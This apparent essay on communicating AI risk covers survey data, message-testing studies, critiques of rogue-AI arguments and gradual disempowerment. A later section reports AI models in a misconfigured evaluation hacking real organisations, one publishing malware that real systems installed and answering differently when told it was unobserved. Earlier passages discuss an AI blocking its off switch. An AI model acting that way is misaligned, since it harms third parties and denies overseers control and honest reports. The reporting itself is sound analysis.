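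People can also make the opposite mistake and see no motive in a system that relentlessly pursues an outcome. The person who told Rethink Priorities that AI has no emotions, and so no reason to take over, may have made this mistake. The chess robot has no emotions, but it still has a reason to block its off switch.

An apparent motive is good evidence of danger only if people infer it from the right signs. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI products persistently pursue some outcome, and that half of the persistent products and half of the others have a friendly voice. If people see a motive in every product with a friendly voice, they will suspect 10 persistent products and 40 others. Only 20 per cent of the products they suspect will be persistent, the same share as among all 100, so their suspicions will be no better than chance. If people instead look for products that find a way round obstacles,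 they might pick out 16 persistent products and 8 others, and two thirds of their suspicions would be correct.

### How AI experts divide

AI experts also disagree about whether future systems will have goals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One is the view that AI is a controllable tool. Experts who expected future AI to have no goals or drives also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

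| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

These are clusters of beliefs, not separate groups of people, and many experts must have held beliefs from both. At least 20 per cent agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them (43 + 77 − 100).

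The clusters suggest that experts, like the people described by version C, worry more about advanced AI if they expect it to have goals. But a tool can be dangerous too, as some experts noted when answering in their own words. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow harms to society, such as fake news and rising inequality, and called it a misconception that catastrophic risk stems from rogue AI.

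Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Experts who knew it well or fairly well were less likely than the others to expect AI to be a tool without goals (29 per cent compared with 41). However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about such ideas, so the worry may have come first. Field also gave each expert a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and it hardly changed their views. This is some evidence against the idea that they only needed to hear the arguments, although one short text cannot teach much.

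Only about 10 per cent of the experts Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

One expert wrote that today's language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Tarsney agrees that they are not particularly agent-like by themselves, but notes that developers can build them into larger systems that take a goal from a user, make a plan and carry it out. So the same model could be a tool in one product and part of an agent in another.

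### A critique of rogue-AI arguments, and a reply

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their assumptions poorly supported. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Many papers also extrapolated from today's AI to a vaguely defined artificial general intelligence, or calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none discussed the chips, infrastructure, companies and politics that AI depends on.

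Bareis and colleagues also worry that dramatic scenarios distract politicians from the harm that AI already does. If so, even reasonable fear of a machine's motives has a drawback.

The criticism about consciousness is fair to papers that rely on it, but Omohundro's argument does not, because his chess robot only has to compare two numbers of games. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that catastrophic risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and they decline to estimate the probability of extinction. A formula such as the one for the water system can show how goals and capability combine without predicting how likely a disaster is. Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of indexed journals, in September 2024, so they did not cover preprints or later work such as Tarsney's and Thorstad's.

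Their complaint about missing social and material conditions is harder to answer. The water example assumes that a system can damage any critical component it identifies. If it has the necessary access only one time in ten, its chance of success falls from about 90 per cent to about 9. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this point and list access and weak safeguards among the conditions for an autonomous AI to cause a catastrophe. In practice, the people who own and deploy the system decide what it can reach, so any judgement of its danger must consider them as well as its goals.

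## Explaining the risks of capable systems that have no goals of their own

If people decide what an AI system can access and what it is for, a useful warning about the system has to mention those people. Such a warning is harder to write than a story about a machine that turns on its makers, because it may have no villain. An account of how hospitals came to rely on a faulty program, for example, may include only busy people making ordinary decisions.

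### Who is responsible when the machine wants nothing

The easiest case to explain is someone deliberately using a capable tool to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this misuse and points out that the system may work exactly as its designers intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks. The audience can blame the user, who has a motive, and also the company that supplied the tool, if it could have foreseen the misuse and did little to prevent it.

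A second kind of harm comes from errors repeated at scale, as when a program that is rarely wrong makes millions of decisions. The audience can hold the maker responsible for the error rate and the buyer responsible for relying on the program. Assigning responsibility gets harder when several systems are involved. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes error cascades, in which one system makes a mistake and other systems act on it.

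Stuart Russell has also written about harms that involve no goal-driven robot like his coffee fetcher. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Each company could have said that its own algorithm worked as intended. The paper classifies large-scale harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they meant any harm. It calls cases like the crash "diffusion of responsibility". A separate category covers creators who knowingly accept harm to society as a side effect of making a profit, much as Hawking's engineer accepted harm to the ants.

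The hardest case to explain is a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without an AI planning anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human workers will lose business to those that don't. Governments that get most of their taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that profit from the change will use their money to influence politics and culture in its favour.

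People might not notice their share of the economy shrinking, because they could be getting richer. Suppose workers earn 60 units in an economy of 100. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and the workers' share falls to 12 per cent. They now earn 120 units, twice as much as before, but their share has fallen by four fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford basic necessities.

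In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, by contrast, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which disinformation, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment make each other worse. Criminals and governments cause some of these problems on purpose, so the story combines misuse with harm that nobody intends.

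Both accounts are scenarios with no actual case to support them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both, noting that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if, for example, unemployed people stop buying things and companies have less money to spend on better AI.

Blame for a gradual loss of influence is hard to assign, because any one company that replaces its accountants with software does very little to disempower humanity. It is more useful to tell the audience who could change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

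Experts' lists of risks seldom include harms from AI systems interacting. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of those they could classify, they attributed 42 per cent to the actions of AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and found intentional and unintentional risks equally common, at 35 per cent each. Only 7 per cent of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, as in the flash crash. These figures show how often experts mention a risk, not how likely it is.

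### Invoking a villain

Someone explaining these risks can present the AI as a villain, name the people and companies that make the decisions, describe how the harm would happen, or give numbers. A villain gets attention, but critics say dramatic stories distract people from what AI is already doing. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

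In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this criticism in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

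The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. "n.s." means not significant after correcting for the large number of tests, and a dash means no result for that study.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
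| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem more plausible but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

The −0.42 in Study 2 only just missed significance. If the estimates from Studies 2 and 3 are about equally precise, they average −0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.2. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the true effect could be zero or a small fall of about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

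Ratings also cannot show every kind of distraction. A person can rate both dangers higher, but a parliament that spends a week on one has a week less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, so their results do not address Bareis and colleagues' worry about politicians. These experiments are also only a rough test of how stories about machines with bad intentions affect people, because a story about catastrophe does not have to include such a machine.

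Longer explanations can change people's minds much more. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50 per cent suggests.

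Describing an AI with hostile intentions may not be the most persuasive way to explain the risks. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or powerless, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Arguments about human processes getting out of control, including one about catastrophic tools, raised the estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents did.

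This is only weak evidence, because each argument had about 45 readers. In the whole sample, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones.

The main problem with portraying AI as a villain is that it misinforms people about systems that have no goals. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Villain stories also give sceptics the easy reply that AI has no emotions, which is a good answer to a story about a hateful machine but doesn't address a warning about faulty hospital software.

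### Naming the people who decide

Naming people fits what many in the audience already believe, since more Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried about humans using AI for harm than about AI agents. It can also appeal across political lines. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* tested five policy messages in a study that included a survey of 2,774 British adults. It reports that presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of tech billionaires was the only approach that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK.

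That result concerns support for regulation and does not show that people understood any particular danger better. Someone could favour reining in billionaires without understanding how a hospital program can go wrong.

Blaming executives works well for misuse and careless errors, where someone could have decided differently, but badly for gradual disempowerment. If one greedy chief executive resigned, his successor would face the same competitors and would probably replace the same workers. Blaming an executive can therefore be as misleading as imagining a malicious AI. It can also encourage conspiracy beliefs, which increased along with worry when Zhao and colleagues told people that an app served its developers.

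Naming decisions as well as people would probably help. A statement like "The hospital bought the program without testing it on its own patients" makes clear who is responsible and what they should have done, without implying a plot. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of blame.

### Describing the mechanism and the harm

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about harms that people can imagine in their own lives. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

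In a study by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This suggests that people can find a message compelling even if it doesn't describe a malicious AI, since AI can take jobs without wanting anything. However, the study did not vary whether the AI seemed to have a motive.

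The method also only ranks messages against each other, so the ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. The ranking fits with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a story about catastrophe can raise concern even if people pick a story about their jobs when they have to choose between the two. Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain.

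Trippenbach and colleagues' advice goes well beyond these data. They recommend starting with concerns about jobs and children, then using the public pressure to win safeguards that would also help against catastrophes, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They draw an analogy to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause. They acknowledge that the analogy is not a prediction and that a campaign could stall at something narrow, like age limits for chatbots. People who join such a campaign may learn nothing about the other dangers.

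Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These tendencies are well documented elsewhere, but the researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that such tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the articles that warned of danger did make readers more negative about AI, so people do not simply ignore such warnings.

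Campaigners can also present several kinds of message in order. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who used dials to record their reactions to messages. Engagious recommends a story that starts with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moves on to an AI model that broke out of its test environment, and then turns to future catastrophes and what the government should do. Among the future dangers, the story puts people misusing AI before AI acting alone. Focus groups can help find messages that people dislike or misunderstand, but they are too small to show how the whole public would respond.

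### Giving numbers

Quoting experts' estimates of a risk may reassure some people. In AI Impacts' survey, the least effective argument was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. Half of the participants had started with an estimate of 11 per cent or more, and a reader who commented on the results suggested that the experts' lower figure may have reassured them.

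If that is right, the same number would alarm someone who had expected 1 per cent and calm someone who had expected 20. People who clicked on a range of percentages also gave lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the options went as low as "less than 1 per cent".

Numbers are more useful when someone can measure them. A hospital can count how often a program is wrong and compare its error rate with that of the hospital's doctors, which gives patients something to check, but nobody can measure the chance of extinction this way. A single percentage for extinction also does not describe how it would happen, so it cannot help people decide which safeguards to demand. This too is inference, because no study described here has tested whether error rates help the public understand AI better.

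### The same hazard in three versions

Suppose a company rents out an AI program that finds security flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The program does in an afternoon what used to take experts a month, and water companies need 60 days to repair a flaw. It never does anything unless a customer asks. A campaigner could describe this hazard in three ways:

- **Villain:** "A rogue AI is hunting for a way to cut off your water."
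- **User's motive:** "Criminals can rent an AI that shows them how to cut off your water, then demand a ransom."
- **Mechanism only:** "An AI program can find flaws in the software behind your water supply in an afternoon. Repairs take two months."

The villain version is the shortest and probably the easiest to remember. It correctly conveys that something is searching for weak points, which is more dangerous than a random fault. But it's false, because the program isn't searching on its own initiative. It also suggests the wrong solution, because switching off one rogue machine would not help if any customer could start another copy.

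The version about criminals correctly attributes the motive to them and explains why someone might attack a water company. Readers will probably want the police to catch the criminals and the company behind the program to check its customers, and both would help. But they might not think to ask the water company to work faster. The message also leaves out accidents, even though an honest engineer using the program to test the pumps could shut them down by mistake.

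The mechanism version covers criminals, hostile governments and clumsy engineers, and it suggests a solution that works against all of them. If the water company cut its repair time from 60 days to 10, each known flaw would be open to attack for 50 fewer days. Its weakness is that nobody in it does anything wrong, so readers may not see whom to complain to, or may not realise there is anything to complain about.

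A fourth version could combine the mechanism with the decisions behind it: "An AI program can find flaws in the software that runs your water supply in an afternoon. The company that rents it out does not check its customers, and your water company takes two months to fix such flaws." This is accurate if the company makes no checks, and it lets people demand both customer checks and faster repairs. It is also the longest version, so some readers will stop before the end.

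Nobody has tested these messages, but it would be easy. Researchers could show each version to a random group and ask how worried people were, what they thought should happen and who should do it. They could then tell everyone that the program acts only when a customer asks, and see whose worry disappears. A second survey a month later would show what people remembered.

### Between a tool and a villain

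In some real incidents, AI systems have behaved like neither passive tools nor villains. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found a fourth case in August and published a longer assessment of all four in September.

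In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the test wrongly and left the connection open. Anthropic identified two main problems: the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The models differed in how far they went. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, but noted that its next step would work whether or not this was true. In reruns with edited evidence, it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research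 model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other AI systems and no goal beyond the assigned task. Still, it's hard to be sure what Mythos 5 "believed". When investigators questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

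These models pursued a goal that people had given them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while humans set those goals and its operating conditions. The term fits these incidents fairly well. It also allows blame to be shared between the company that misconfigured the tests and Anthropic, which trained the models and ran them without their usual safeguards. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

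Anthropic has an interest in how people see its products, and it had signed an agreement for an outside organisation, METR, to investigate independently. These tests are separate from one by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

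Small differences in wording can suggest quite different motives:

| Who wrote it | Wording | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | models reached the internet "and then gained unauthorized access" | One thing happened after another |
| Anthropic, September | "recklessness" | The models ignored a danger |
| Infosecurity Magazine | models reached the internet "to hack third-party organizations" | The models went online in order to attack |
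| Engagious, on OpenAI's model | "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception" | The model wanted to get out and hid what it was doing |

The word "to" in Infosecurity Magazine's report may be only a journalist's shorthand, but it implies a purpose that Anthropic did not find. "Escaping" is easier to defend in the OpenAI case, since those models did break out of an isolated environment. Even "recklessness" normally describes someone who knows about a danger and ignores it. It would be plainer to say that the models kept working on their task despite signs that they were on real systems and could do damage.

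The most mechanical description is not always the most accurate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The July account had put too much weight on the faulty set-up and too little on how the models behaved.

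### Attention now and trust later

Campaigners may not need to portray AI as a villain to win people over. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely US voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people often give other issues higher priority. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed five countries in 2025, respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A frightening story might raise AI's ranking for a while.

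Whether that is worth the risk depends partly on how often the campaigner will need the same audience again. Suppose a plain message persuades 24 people out of 100 and a villain story persuades 30. If the audience later finds out that the villain story was false, every further message persuades only 12 people instead of 24. Let q be the probability that they find out, and n the number of further messages. The villain story persuades more people overall only if

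6 > 12 × q × n

With one further message, it is the better choice if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. With five, the chance has to be below 10 per cent. A group that plans to warn people about AI for years should therefore be much more careful than someone who will speak only once. These numbers are invented, and none of the message tests described here followed people long enough to provide real ones. Hoes and Gilardi did not survey the same people twice, and Trippenbach and colleagues collected all their answers in two days.

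Plain messages can also turn out to be false, which the calculation doesn't account for. A campaigner who predicts that AI will take half the jobs in a town by next year will lose trust if it doesn't, even though the prediction doesn't cast AI as a villain. Reassuring messages carry the same risk, as Anthropic's July explanation did. After an incident, the safest approach is probably to report what the system did, say separately why it might have done it, and make clear that the explanation could change.
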